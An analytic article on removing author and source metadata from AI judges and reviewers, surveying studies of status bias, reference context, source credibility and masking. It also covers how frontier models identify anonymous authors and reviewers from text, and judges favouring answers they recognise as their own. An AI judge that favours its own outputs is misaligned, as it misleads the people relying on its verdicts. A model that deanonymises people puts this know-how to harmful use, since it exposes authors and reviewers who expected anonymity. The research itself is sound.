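ICML, another leading machine learning conference, left the use of AI to individual reviewers in 2026. The stricter of the two rules in its *LLM Policy* bars reviewers from using language models. The looser rule lets them use a model to help understand a paper, but ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* forbids asking it for strengths and weaknesses or having it write the review. Authors can insist on the stricter rule. Under the looser one, reviewers choose what to give the model, which could include a preprint showing the authors' names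 or another reviewer's comments. A conference that supplies the AI reviewer itself has more control over what the model is given.

Search is hard to give up because it can help a reviewer place a paper among earlier work. King and Worthington tested an AI reviewer on 124 anonymised manuscripts, once without tools and once with web access and a specially written prompt. The version with web access averaged 12.4 searches per review, and each search could have revealed the author's identity. AAAI's reviewer had the same problem on a far larger scale.

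Even a perfectly blind AI reviewer may be a poor judge of which papers to accept. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. AAAI-26 also used GPT-5, so its decision to leave out scores seems sensible.

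### From human reviewers to AI judges

The human trials are most useful for judging the size of an AI judge's bias. If we treat the four recommendations in the Nobel trial as points from 1 to 4, Smith's name raised the average from 1.77 to 2.57, or 27% of the scale's range. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' audit, a famous man's name raised GPT-4o mini's score by 8% of the range and barely changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one paper and one laureate, but fame seems to have affected these models' scores less than the human reviewers'.

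In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected from each paper and its author. Reviewers gave students lower scores mostly because of expectations about things other than the paper's quality, particularly how engaging the talk would be. Neither these expectations nor beliefs about quality explained the gap in scores between institutions, so reviewers may simply have preferred prestigious ones. An AI judge might favour the same authors for different reasons, so a remedy that works on people, such as correcting their beliefs about students, may not work on a model.

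Testing a model is also much easier. The human trials had to compare different people, who often disagreed. The scores that Uchida's blind reviewers gave to the same paper had a correlation of only 0.23. A conference can have one model review every submission several times with the names and several times without, and store its exact input, including search results. This would avoid the self-selection that complicated the WSDM and Nobel trials. But the other half of Uchida's experiment, finding out which papers succeeded, would still take years.

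The same consistency makes a model's bias more dangerous. Uchida's conference had 245 reviewers, whose preferences partly cancelled out. AAAI-26 used one system for all 22,977 papers, so any bias it had toward certain authors could have skewed all its reviews in the same way.

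## Tests in which context helps the judge

AAAI could have kept its AI reviewer from finding preprints that show authors' names by switching off web search, but the reviewer would then have had less information about earlier work. In other settings, a judge that sees only the work can also miss errors, because some can't be detected from the work alone.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that was asked by a user for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

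Those passages are evidence about the work because they can show that a particular claim is wrong. A reference answer or a record of which documents are out of date can do the same. A declared conflict of interest is weaker evidence, but it helps the judge decide which claims to check. An author's status, such as fame or an upvote count, may make the work more likely to be good, but the judge can't check the work against it.

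### Reference answers and source documents

In their study of peer context, Guerra and colleagues also tested how reference answers affect judges. Four small open models rated one correct and one wrong answer to each of 500 questions from each of three question sets. The judges rated every answer with and without the official correct answer in the prompt.

| | Without the reference | With the reference |
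|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.59 | 3.30 |

This large improvement shows the value of evidence rather than reputation, because the reference contained no name, title or popularity count. The result is also close to a best case. The correct answer that the judges rated was the official answer, so a judge with the reference only had to notice that the two matched.

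Kumar and colleagues ran a harder test on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored 56.5 to 58.7% without the document and 77.5 to 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet the worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by almost 19 points.

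More context is not always better, though. When the judges checked news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article (precision is the share of a judge's complaints that point to a real error). There are many good ways to summarise an article, so a judge given one good summary may mistake harmless differences for errors. A plausible but wrong document also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it.

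Hiding a task's requirements from a judge can also make a system worse. In another test, a model's original answers met 84% of the user's requirements. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see those requirements, they met 70%. When the model was only told to revise, they met 87%. A developer who blinds a judge to names should therefore keep the task and its requirements in the prompt.

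### Which documents are still in force

An answer can quote a regulation or technical standard accurately and still be wrong because a newer one has replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice this kind of error. They used internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact record of which documents replace which.

For each of 48 replacements, the test included an answer that cited the old document. It also included 48 correct answers as decoys, each citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judge always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that announced a replacement. An outdated citation counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason.

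With a line from the complete record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The record also reduced false alarms on the decoys, from between 6 and 8 to none for three judges and from 9 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.5. A simple lookup in the record would have done at least as well, but this is still a clear case of context making judges more accurate.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". This table shows how many of those 24 citations each judge caught, followed by its false alarms on the 48 decoys:

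| Judge | Texts only | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 |

Every judge caught fewer of these citations with the incomplete record than with no record, and usually passed the rest without comment. The same happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference. With that wording, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

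When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the detections it had lost, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. The warning also brought back the false alarms.

### Switching between sources

Shah and colleagues suggest that the warning made these three judges trust the texts instead of the record, and that the judges never really combined the two sources. A judge that weighed them would let strong evidence in the texts override an "in force" entry and use the record to settle doubtful cases. Gemini did neither. Without the warning, it passed 22 outdated citations that it had caught when given only the texts. With the warning, it raised as many false alarms as it did without the record.

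The false alarms are weaker evidence of switching than the researchers suggest. They argue that a judge weighing both sources would have no reason to flag more decoys after the warning, because the record was right about the decoys. But the judge couldn't know which "in force" entries were right. If a record omits half of all replacements, an "in force" entry only halves the odds that the document is out of date. If the texts put those odds at 3 to 1, the entry would lower them to 1.5 to 1, so even a perfect judge would keep some of its false alarms. It should drop the least certain ones, though, and the total for the three judges fell only from 23 to 21.

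The judges didn't abandon the record either. Subtracting the 24 affected citations from the totals shows that, with the warning, all four judges caught every outdated citation whose replacement was still in the record. From the texts alone, they had caught between 18 and 23 of those 24. So the judges were still switching between sources, though this was a sensible response to a warning about omissions. They relied on the record when it listed a replacement and mostly went back to the texts when it didn't.

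Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a rule requiring evidence made AI agents less willing to accept a user's correction, whether the user was right or wrong. Alharbi gave an AI editor two AI reviews and the full paper. The editor agreed with the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6. Having the paper as well as the scores apparently did not improve the editor's agreement with the conference.

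### Source credibility as evidence

Fact-checking is one of the few areas where researchers have compared how accurate judgments are when real source information is shown and when it is hidden. A publisher's track record shows how often it has been wrong before, though not whether a particular claim is wrong, so it is weaker than direct evidence but more informative than status alone.

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims for which a web search returned both supporting and opposing pages. People confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. Three models judged the claims with and without ratings of the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. These are the percentages of correct verdicts when the models answered directly:

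| Model | 611 claims, ratings hidden | Ratings shown | 287 claims, ratings hidden | Ratings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 78.4 |

The ratings raised scores in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.8 points. But most of the claims were false, so a model that called every claim false would have scored 79.5% on the larger set and 82.2% on the smaller one. Only Mistral with the ratings beat either score, by a fraction of a point on the larger set. The test therefore shows a small, consistent benefit for models that were not doing the task well.

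How the models received the ratings also mattered. When Ge and colleagues used the ratings to choose which passages the model would read, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.5 points. A reliable publisher's page may not contain the relevant fact, and a model can't work out what is wrong with a misleading page it never sees. They also tested four researchers, who were right 49.5% of the time without the ratings and 50.3% with them. Each researcher had ten claims, so the difference is less than one answer.

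Selecting pages by source worked much better in *AuthorityBench*. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each. A model scored each page's authority from its web address alone, then answered the question using only the top one, three or five pages. Accuracy rose from 51–58% with all ten pages to 63–77% with the selected pages. Choosing pages by authority gave higher accuracy than choosing them by relevance or usefulness for every model and number of pages.

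The largest gain was 22 questions out of 120, which is hard to attribute to chance. But Yao and colleagues chose topics that attract misinformation and deliberately mixed prominent and obscure websites, so source information was unusually likely to help. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) limits its claims to cases where the type of source reveals which documents are unreliable. Such a filter would fail against a forger who can publish on a respectable site.

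Models also don't always judge credibility well. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference.

Unfamiliar sources are a particular problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 gave one website a low credibility rating because it could find no information about the site. The rating was correct, but the same reason would apply to an honest new website or an unknown author. The model also gave a low rating to a think tank that Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly credible, because the think tank seemed ideologically biased.

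Even real evidence is useful only if the judge checks it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models produce an estimate from a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed. They added either valid or impossible statistics to one source's message, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample. Impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the margin-of-error claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

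Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts to check the statistics make models sceptical of good and bad evidence alike. Most of their results support this, but GPT-5.4 was better at telling the two apart when given a checklist of the exact errors to look for. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the source and 1 means adopting its figure, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid statistics fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But a real judge would rarely know in advance which error to expect.

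In a test of 405 people, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found that false medical claims seemed more credible when presented as a chatbot's answer or a forum post.

*Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people take an adviser's motives into account roughly as a Bayesian model would. An AI judge could likewise use a declared conflict of interest as a reason to examine a company's favourable results more closely, without assuming they are false. Nobody appears to have measured whether real declarations make AI judges more accurate, and this deserves more testing.

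### Decisions about people and teams

Sometimes the author's record is part of what the judge has to assess, as with the NIH's question about a team's expertise and resources.

Suppose two teams submit identical plans for a clinical trial. One team completed its last three trials on time, and the other abandoned two of its last three. The plans deserve the same score, but the first team is the safer choice. A judge that never saw their records would have to treat the teams as equal.

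This is a reason to show the judge what the team has done rather than where it works. A university's name is at best a rough guide to whether a team can recruit patients, and *Prestige over merit* found that a model's beliefs about prestige and careers exaggerated real patterns and sometimes reversed them. A list of completed trials leaves less room for such beliefs to affect the judgment. Similarly, a conference that wants engaging speakers would learn more from recordings of candidates' talks than from knowing which candidates are students.

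Records still put newcomers at a disadvantage. A judge may treat missing information as a bad sign, as Llama did with the unknown website, even though a team with no completed trials hasn't failed at any. The funder can tell the judge how to treat a missing record, or have it assess newcomers on other evidence, such as the experience of individual members.

A team's record also doesn't need to influence the plan's score, because a funder can have one judge assess the anonymous plan and another assess the team. But the case for showing AI judges the record rests on reasoning alone, since nobody appears to have tested whether it helps them predict which projects succeed.

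### The shortage of tests with true metadata

Most experiments on social metadata use false or random labels, which contain no information about the work. These experiments can show whether such labels do harm, but not whether true metadata might help. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their invented authors and institutions may not capture the complexity of real ones.

Very few published tests have checked an AI judge's verdicts against known answers both with true metadata shown and with it hidden. The fact-checking experiment did, and publishers' ratings improved results by up to 2.8 points. *AuthorityBench* comes close, but it used the sources to filter pages instead of showing the sources to the judge.

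*Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (2024) is the nearest equivalent for authors' names. GPT-4o mini read the titles and abstracts of two computer science papers and picked the more novel one. The newer paper counted as the right answer. The model's accuracy averaged 68% without the real authors' names and 67% with them.

In the same study, the experimenters also assigned universities to the papers. The model was more accurate when the newer paper had the top research university than when the older one did, but it was most accurate with no universities. We can't learn much about the value of real reputations from either result, because the experimenters assigned the universities and an author's name is a poor clue to which of two papers is newer.

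Trials with human reviewers have used real names. At the neuroscience and decision-making conferences, reviewers who saw the names predicted later success about as well as those who didn't. An AI judge might use the same names better or worse, so these trials don't show whether names would help it.

A more useful test would have a judge estimate, with and without the real author line, how likely published experiments were to replicate when other laboratories repeated them. Heesen's reasoning about the laboratory sciences suggests that names are most likely to help there. The replication attempts would have to be newer than the judge's training data, or the judge might remember their results.

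## Removing metadata and checking that the judge is blind

Blinding a judge, or testing whether real names help it, requires a version of the judge that can't see them. A conference can only take the names off a paper and ask its human reviewers not to look for them. But software assembles everything an AI judge reads, so the developer can control it field by field.

### Passing only permitted fields

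The safest pipeline starts with an empty prompt and adds only the fields on a short list, such as the title, abstract, main text and rubric. Many pipelines instead start with the whole record and delete the fields known to cause problems, so if the submission platform later adds a field for the author's country, the judge will see it until somebody notices.

The same limits have to apply to anything the judge can look up. A judge with access to the submission platform could fetch hidden fields, and a platform fault can also expose them. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) describes a fault in OpenReview that exposed the authors, reviewers and area chairs of more than 10,000 ICLR 2026 submissions, about 45% of the conference.

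The program that runs the judge can also give it identifying information. In an early run for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it named that person as the author of a text. The researchers then ran most of their tests through a direct connection to the models, which carried no account details.

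After that, the text itself needs cleaning, and most of the steps can remove something useful:

| What to remove | What the judge may lose |
|---|---|
| Author lines, email addresses, filenames and file properties | Little, unless the team is part of the decision |
| Acknowledgments | Declarations of funding and conflicts of interest |
| Self-citations | A way to see what is new since the authors' last paper |
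| Links to code and data | The chance to inspect them |
| Earlier scores and attempt numbers | Evidence from a careful earlier judge |
| Model names | The meaning of an answer that discusses a model |
| Web search | Knowledge of earlier work |

Identifying details can often be hidden without removing useful information. Authors can cite their own papers in the third person, as AAAI requires. The pipeline can replace a link with an anonymous copy of the code, and a declaration of interests can state that one author works for the drug's manufacturer without naming the author. When the judge compares two chatbots, the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" are enough.

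Search is harder to clean. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that AI agents on the open web can work out who is behind an online account from a summary of its profile. A developer who needs search can strip author names from every result and drop any result that closely matches the submission. But this filter could also hide a stranger's earlier paper with the same idea, which a novelty check should find. The pipeline has the author names, so it can keep a close match unless it shares an author with the submission.

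### What masking does to the evidence

Removing names from inside a text can do more damage than deleting an author line. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on transcripts of companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each company's credit rating was to fall, first from the original transcript and then from a version in which software had masked names, numbers and places.

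Scores from the original transcripts predicted real downgrades over the next twelve months better than scores from the masked ones. The masked scores added no significant information beyond the original scores. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so its scores probably did not just reflect memorized outcomes.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a firm announcing that it will lay off 10,000 employees. This is bad news about a struggling retailer, but it may be good news about a profitable technology company that is cutting costs. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees." About 41% of the accuracy lost to masking was lost because the model missed evidence or used different evidence, and the other 59% because it read the same passage differently.

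Company names matter more in finance than author names do in most papers, so a journal shouldn't expect losses this large from removing an author line. An automatic name remover that runs through the whole text could do more harm, for example by turning Parkinson's disease into "PERSON_1's disease". *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing each identifying detail with a similar one from another text, which keeps the sentences natural. In a scientific paper, though, a swapped place or number could make a true statement false.

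Wu and colleagues also offer a way to find the documents that masking has changed most. With both scores put on a standard scale, they write

masked score = *ρ* × original score + *u*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores and *u* is what masking did to that particular document. Their "anonymization gap" estimates the size of *u* without any data on outcomes. The larger the gap, the worse the masked score predicted downgrades.

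A conference could have a person inspect papers with a large gap between their original and masked scores. But it couldn't assume that the masked score was the less accurate one, because a famous name that inflated the original score would also produce a large gap.

### Metadata ablation and its trap

To find out which fields affect verdicts, the obvious method is to remove each field in turn. In this invented example, that method fails:

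| What the judge sees | Papers accepted |
|---|---|
| Affiliation and email domain | 40% |
| Affiliation only | 40% |
| Email domain only | 40% |
| Neither | 34% |

Together, the affiliation and the email domain (stanford.edu) raise the acceptance rate by six points. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other still identifies the university. A tester who removed them only one at a time would therefore call both harmless.

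Real submissions can reveal the same fact in many places, such as an acknowledgment, a link to a laboratory's code and the name of a local computer cluster. The judge's verdict may not change until all of them are removed. Testing every combination of removals soon becomes impractical, since ten fields have 1,024 combinations and each needs repeated runs.

An approach that needs fewer runs starts by comparing all the fields with none of them. If the difference exceeds what repeated runs of the same prompt produce, the tester then tests the bare text with each field added on its own. In the example, either field alone raises acceptance from 34% to 40%, so this method catches both. Wu and colleagues similarly left one kind of detail unmasked at a time. Unmasking numbers or the names of companies or people recovered much more of the original score than unmasking places did, but no single kind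 of detail recovered all of it.

Adding fields back one at a time can miss combinations that identify someone. For example, a common surname and a small department may together identify one person even if neither does alone. The tester should therefore also add and remove groups of fields that might point to the same person or institution.

Removing metadata, like swapping labels, can change individual verdicts without changing the total, so the tester needs to compare verdicts paper by paper. The pipeline should also delete each field's label along with its contents, because "Affiliation: [removed]" is itself a cue that something was hidden.

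### Naming the author from the text

A judge can still recognize who wrote a paper after the metadata is removed. *Prestige over merit* removed the authors' names from its ten papers, but GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of them without internet access. The journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints, working papers and press coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers therefore had to reword the titles and abstracts. A conference can't reword submissions this way, because it would be judging different papers from the ones it received.

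Models can also identify who wrote a text they have never seen. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 unpublished reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the researchers had been a program chair and ran this part alone. Each model had to name the writer from a single review, without web search, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

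Two other experiments gave the system a list to choose from. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave older open models a title, an abstract and five possible authors. Wang and Luo started with signed reviews and removed names, affiliations, email addresses, researcher ID numbers, profile links, signatures and the platform's standard wording. They read 500 of the cleaned reviews and found no direct clues to the reviewers' identities. Their system then tried to match each review to a paper by the same person, using the paper's title, abstract and published reply to reviewers.

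| Test | Possible answers | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, private reviews | anyone | 55% | near 0% |
| Fable 5.2, 2,000 of those reviews | 3,672 listed reviewers | 76% | near 0% |
| Fable 5.2, 120 new papers on language processing | anyone, with any co-author counted as correct | 46% | near 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, titles and abstracts | five people in the same field | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, titles and abstracts | five people from any field | 69% | 20% |
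| Wang and Luo's system, cleaned reviews | about 414 papers | 35% | 0.5% |

The second row understates how much the list helped. Some reviewers had opted out of the public list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore identified about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have identified. An AI judge at a conference could similarly identify authors if its prompt included a list of them, for example to check for conflicts of interest.

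Wang and Luo's figure rose to 56% when they used a stronger language model for the final ranking. They tested only 298 reviews, using a system built specifically to find matches. Their result shows that the cleaned text still contains clues to the reviewer's identity, but not that an ordinary judge would notice them.

Gloire and Mitra's comparison of models with people is doubtful. They conclude that models are far better at identifying authors because twenty graduate researchers picked the right author only 11% of the time, but random guessing would have scored 20%. The researchers put the true author among their top four 61% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing. Results so far below chance suggest a problem with the test, perhaps in how it treated people who gave several candidates the same confidence.

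### What gives authors away

Blinding rules usually target self-citations. Fable 5.2 named an author for 72% of the new papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of those that didn't. Some of this gap may come from who the authors are, since established researchers have more work to cite. Even if removing self-citations closed the gap entirely, the model would still name an author for about two in five papers.

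A paper's subject alone can reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 papers that a detector labelled as human-written, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model had the full text and named one author, it was right 76% of the time.

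Rewriting a text hides its author's style, but the subject can still reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their authors harder to recognise. On a second set of private reviews, identification fell from about 41% to 15%, but Opus 5.5's success at identifying who wrote papers fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewriting submissions is therefore a poor choice for a conference, because it would damage the writing the conference has to judge and add almost no anonymity.

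The models mostly identify people who are familiar to them. The researchers asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly named the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of the reviews by people it rated 0. Blinding therefore works less well for famous authors than for unknown ones.

Gloire and Mitra found that their models included a paper's most published author in their small group of possible authors about as often as its least published author (54% against 52%). But these models had a list of names to match against a subject. Fame matters much more when a model has to produce the name itself.

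### Recognising a model's own writing

In comparisons of chatbots, the hidden author is a model, sometimes the same one that is judging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early research disagreed about whether models can recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models which of them had written a text. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing, and on the longer texts they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers.

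A year later, neutral labels offer much less protection. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models. They did much worse with the other eight companies and seldom identified the exact model. All three attributed at least 89% of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. These errors matter too, because a judge that favoured Claude would also favour Kimi texts it mistook for Claude's.

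*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) examines whether judges favour answers they recognise as their own. Five models judged pairs of answers to reading questions, and one answer in the pair was often the judge's own. The paper concentrates on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Judges that recognised their own answer were more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.63.

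Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The same change affected judges that had written neither answer much less, so a drop in quality can't explain most of the effect.

The next step was to remove the difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. Recognition and self-preference both went up. With the style equal, the judge seems to have picked the answer it agreed with and claimed that one as its own. Redaction can't stop a judge from preferring an answer it believes. The result also makes the correlation between recognition and self-preference harder to interpret, since a model may treat "which answer is yours?" and "which answer is right?" as nearly the same question.

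Chae and colleagues found that a clue to authorship can be present without affecting scores. A simple classifier identified which of ten models had picked a set of story ingredients 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. When the judges saw no labels, their apparent preference of 0.18 points for their own sets disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. However, the judges may not have recognised their own sets, even though the classifier often could.

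### Debates without names

When agents debate, a developer can hide who gave each answer while leaving the answers visible. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate*. Each agent saw its own previous answer and that of another copy of the same model, either labelled "self" and "peer" or unlabelled.

They counted what happened when the two answers differed. Conformity is how often the agent switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it kept its own. In their model of the debate,

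conformity − obstinacy = (*b*<sub>peer</sub> − *b*<sub>self</sub> + *w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>) / *T*

Here *b* is the agent's prior belief in each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it, and *T* is its total belief across all answers. Without labels, the two weights are equal and cancel. The beliefs also cancel on average, because the agents are copies of one model.

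On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19% when answers were labelled. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Labels made agents lean towards the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

An even split shows only that the agent no longer favours either speaker, and choosing at random would also produce one. The effect on correct answers is better evidence. Without labels, Qwen abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 64.3% less often, but also corrected a wrong answer 14.9% less often. If both rates had started at 80%, they would have fallen to about 29% and 68%, a large net gain.

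The lost corrections are still a drawback, and the result comes from copies of one model, where neither speaker deserves more trust. If one agent has a better record, hiding who is speaking discards that information. A panel can also still see how many agents support each answer and can follow the majority.

### A leakage test

A developer can test for leaks by giving the judge, in a separate session, exactly the input it would use for a verdict and asking it to guess the hidden attribute. The judge should have the same tools and reasoning effort as in real use. On Reddit comments by people it had only a little information about, Fable 5.2's success rate rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

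The model's accuracy should then be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If 70% of submissions come from well-known universities, always guessing "well-known" scores 70%, so a score of 72% is almost no evidence that the model can recognize where a submission came from. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o guess facts about students from their school essays. When it was willing to guess, it identified gender correctly 86 to 96% of the time and whether the student was a native English speaker 75 to 87% of the time. The classes had about as many boys as girls, so always guessing the same gender would have been right only about half the time. But native speakers wrote 75 to 97% of the essays on each topic, so always answering "native" would have done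 about as well as GPT-4o or better.

A failure to guess is also weak evidence that the judge is blind. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the direct connection, which suggests that the setup, rather than an inability to guess, caused many of the missing answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can be used to tell its own short summaries from human ones, so a model may have information that its stated guess doesn't reflect.

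If the model guesses better than chance, the developer still has to check whether its verdicts vary with its guesses. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the essays in separate sessions. Its scores were more biased by language background when it had correctly identified that background. The guess may have affected the score, but it may also be that the essays with the most obvious language errors were both the easiest to identify and the hardest to score fairly.

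The same problem would arise with papers, because a strong paper may look as if it came from a strong university. Mahbub and Feng's synonym test is a better method. The developer changes a clue to the author's identity without changing the quality of the work, confirms that the judge's guesses about the author change, and checks whether its verdicts change too. A judge that can't recognise the author in either version serves as the control.

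A conference that knows its authors can also run a simple check in advance by asking the model how familiar it is with each name, without showing it any papers. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified about 1 to 4% of texts by people they rated 0 for familiarity and about 60% of texts by people they rated 3. The conference needs to repeat the check whenever it changes the judge. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, even though the two models came out less than two months apart.

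### Is a machine easier to blind than a person?

A developer can store every word an AI judge received, but nobody can do this for a human reviewer, who may have heard the work at a conference. The developer can also ask the model to guess the author in a separate request without affecting its next verdict. Human reviewers often recognise senior authors too, but conference organisers can't easily measure how often, because asking reviewers to guess may change how they review.

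A human reviewer knows one field, but a leading model has been trained on information about almost everyone who has published widely. Nobody outside the lab that trained it can inspect the training data, and an author can't remove what the model has already learned. It is easier to verify what an AI judge was given than what a human reviewer was given, but an input without metadata is weaker proof of blindness than it was with older models.

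Blinding still helps when the judge can guess who wrote some of the papers. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 points when it sees a famous name and can recognise 60% of famous authors from their papers. Even if it gave the full bonus to every famous author it recognised, hiding the names would cut the average bonus to 0.24 points. But unknown authors would still often compete against authors who got the full 0.4 points.

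## Warnings, consistency checks and judging blind first

Developers can't always remove the metadata. A judge that checks whether a revision fixed earlier problems needs to know what those problems were, and the old score often comes with them. An author may also mention their job title in the text. If such information has to stay in the prompt, developers can still try to limit its influence.

### Telling the judge to ignore a score

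The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two such instructions by having GPT-4.1 score a summary. The warning told the model to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and ended "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." The step-by-step instruction told it to assess each criterion separately, with evidence from the answer, before scoring. With each prompt, GPT-4.1 scored the summary 100 times without a note about a prior score and 100 times with a note giving each of four low prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

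| Prompt | Average without the note | Average with the note | Difference | Change per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |

Neither instruction reduced the effect of the note. The difference between the warning and the ordinary prompt could be chance, but step-by-step reasoning made the effect clearly larger. It also used 18% more tokens, compared with 6% more for the warning.

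The warning only made GPT-4.1 more lenient. With the note in the prompt, it raised the average score from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the acceptance cutoff of 4.0, but it raised the average slightly more when there was no note to ignore. A test without that second comparison would have made the warning look useful.

The last column of the table shows a second way to misread the result. A note can affect the score through its presence and through the number it contains:

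effect of the note = *s* + *b* × prior score

Here *s* is a fixed shift and *b* is the change per extra point. The warning brought *b* almost to zero, so GPT-4.1 no longer gave lower scores after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. But the fixed shift remained. Straight lines through the published averages and slopes give these effects at the two extremes:

| Prompt | Effect of a prior score of 1.0 | Effect of a prior score of 3.9 |
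|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Warning | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| Step by step | −1.38 | +0.09 |

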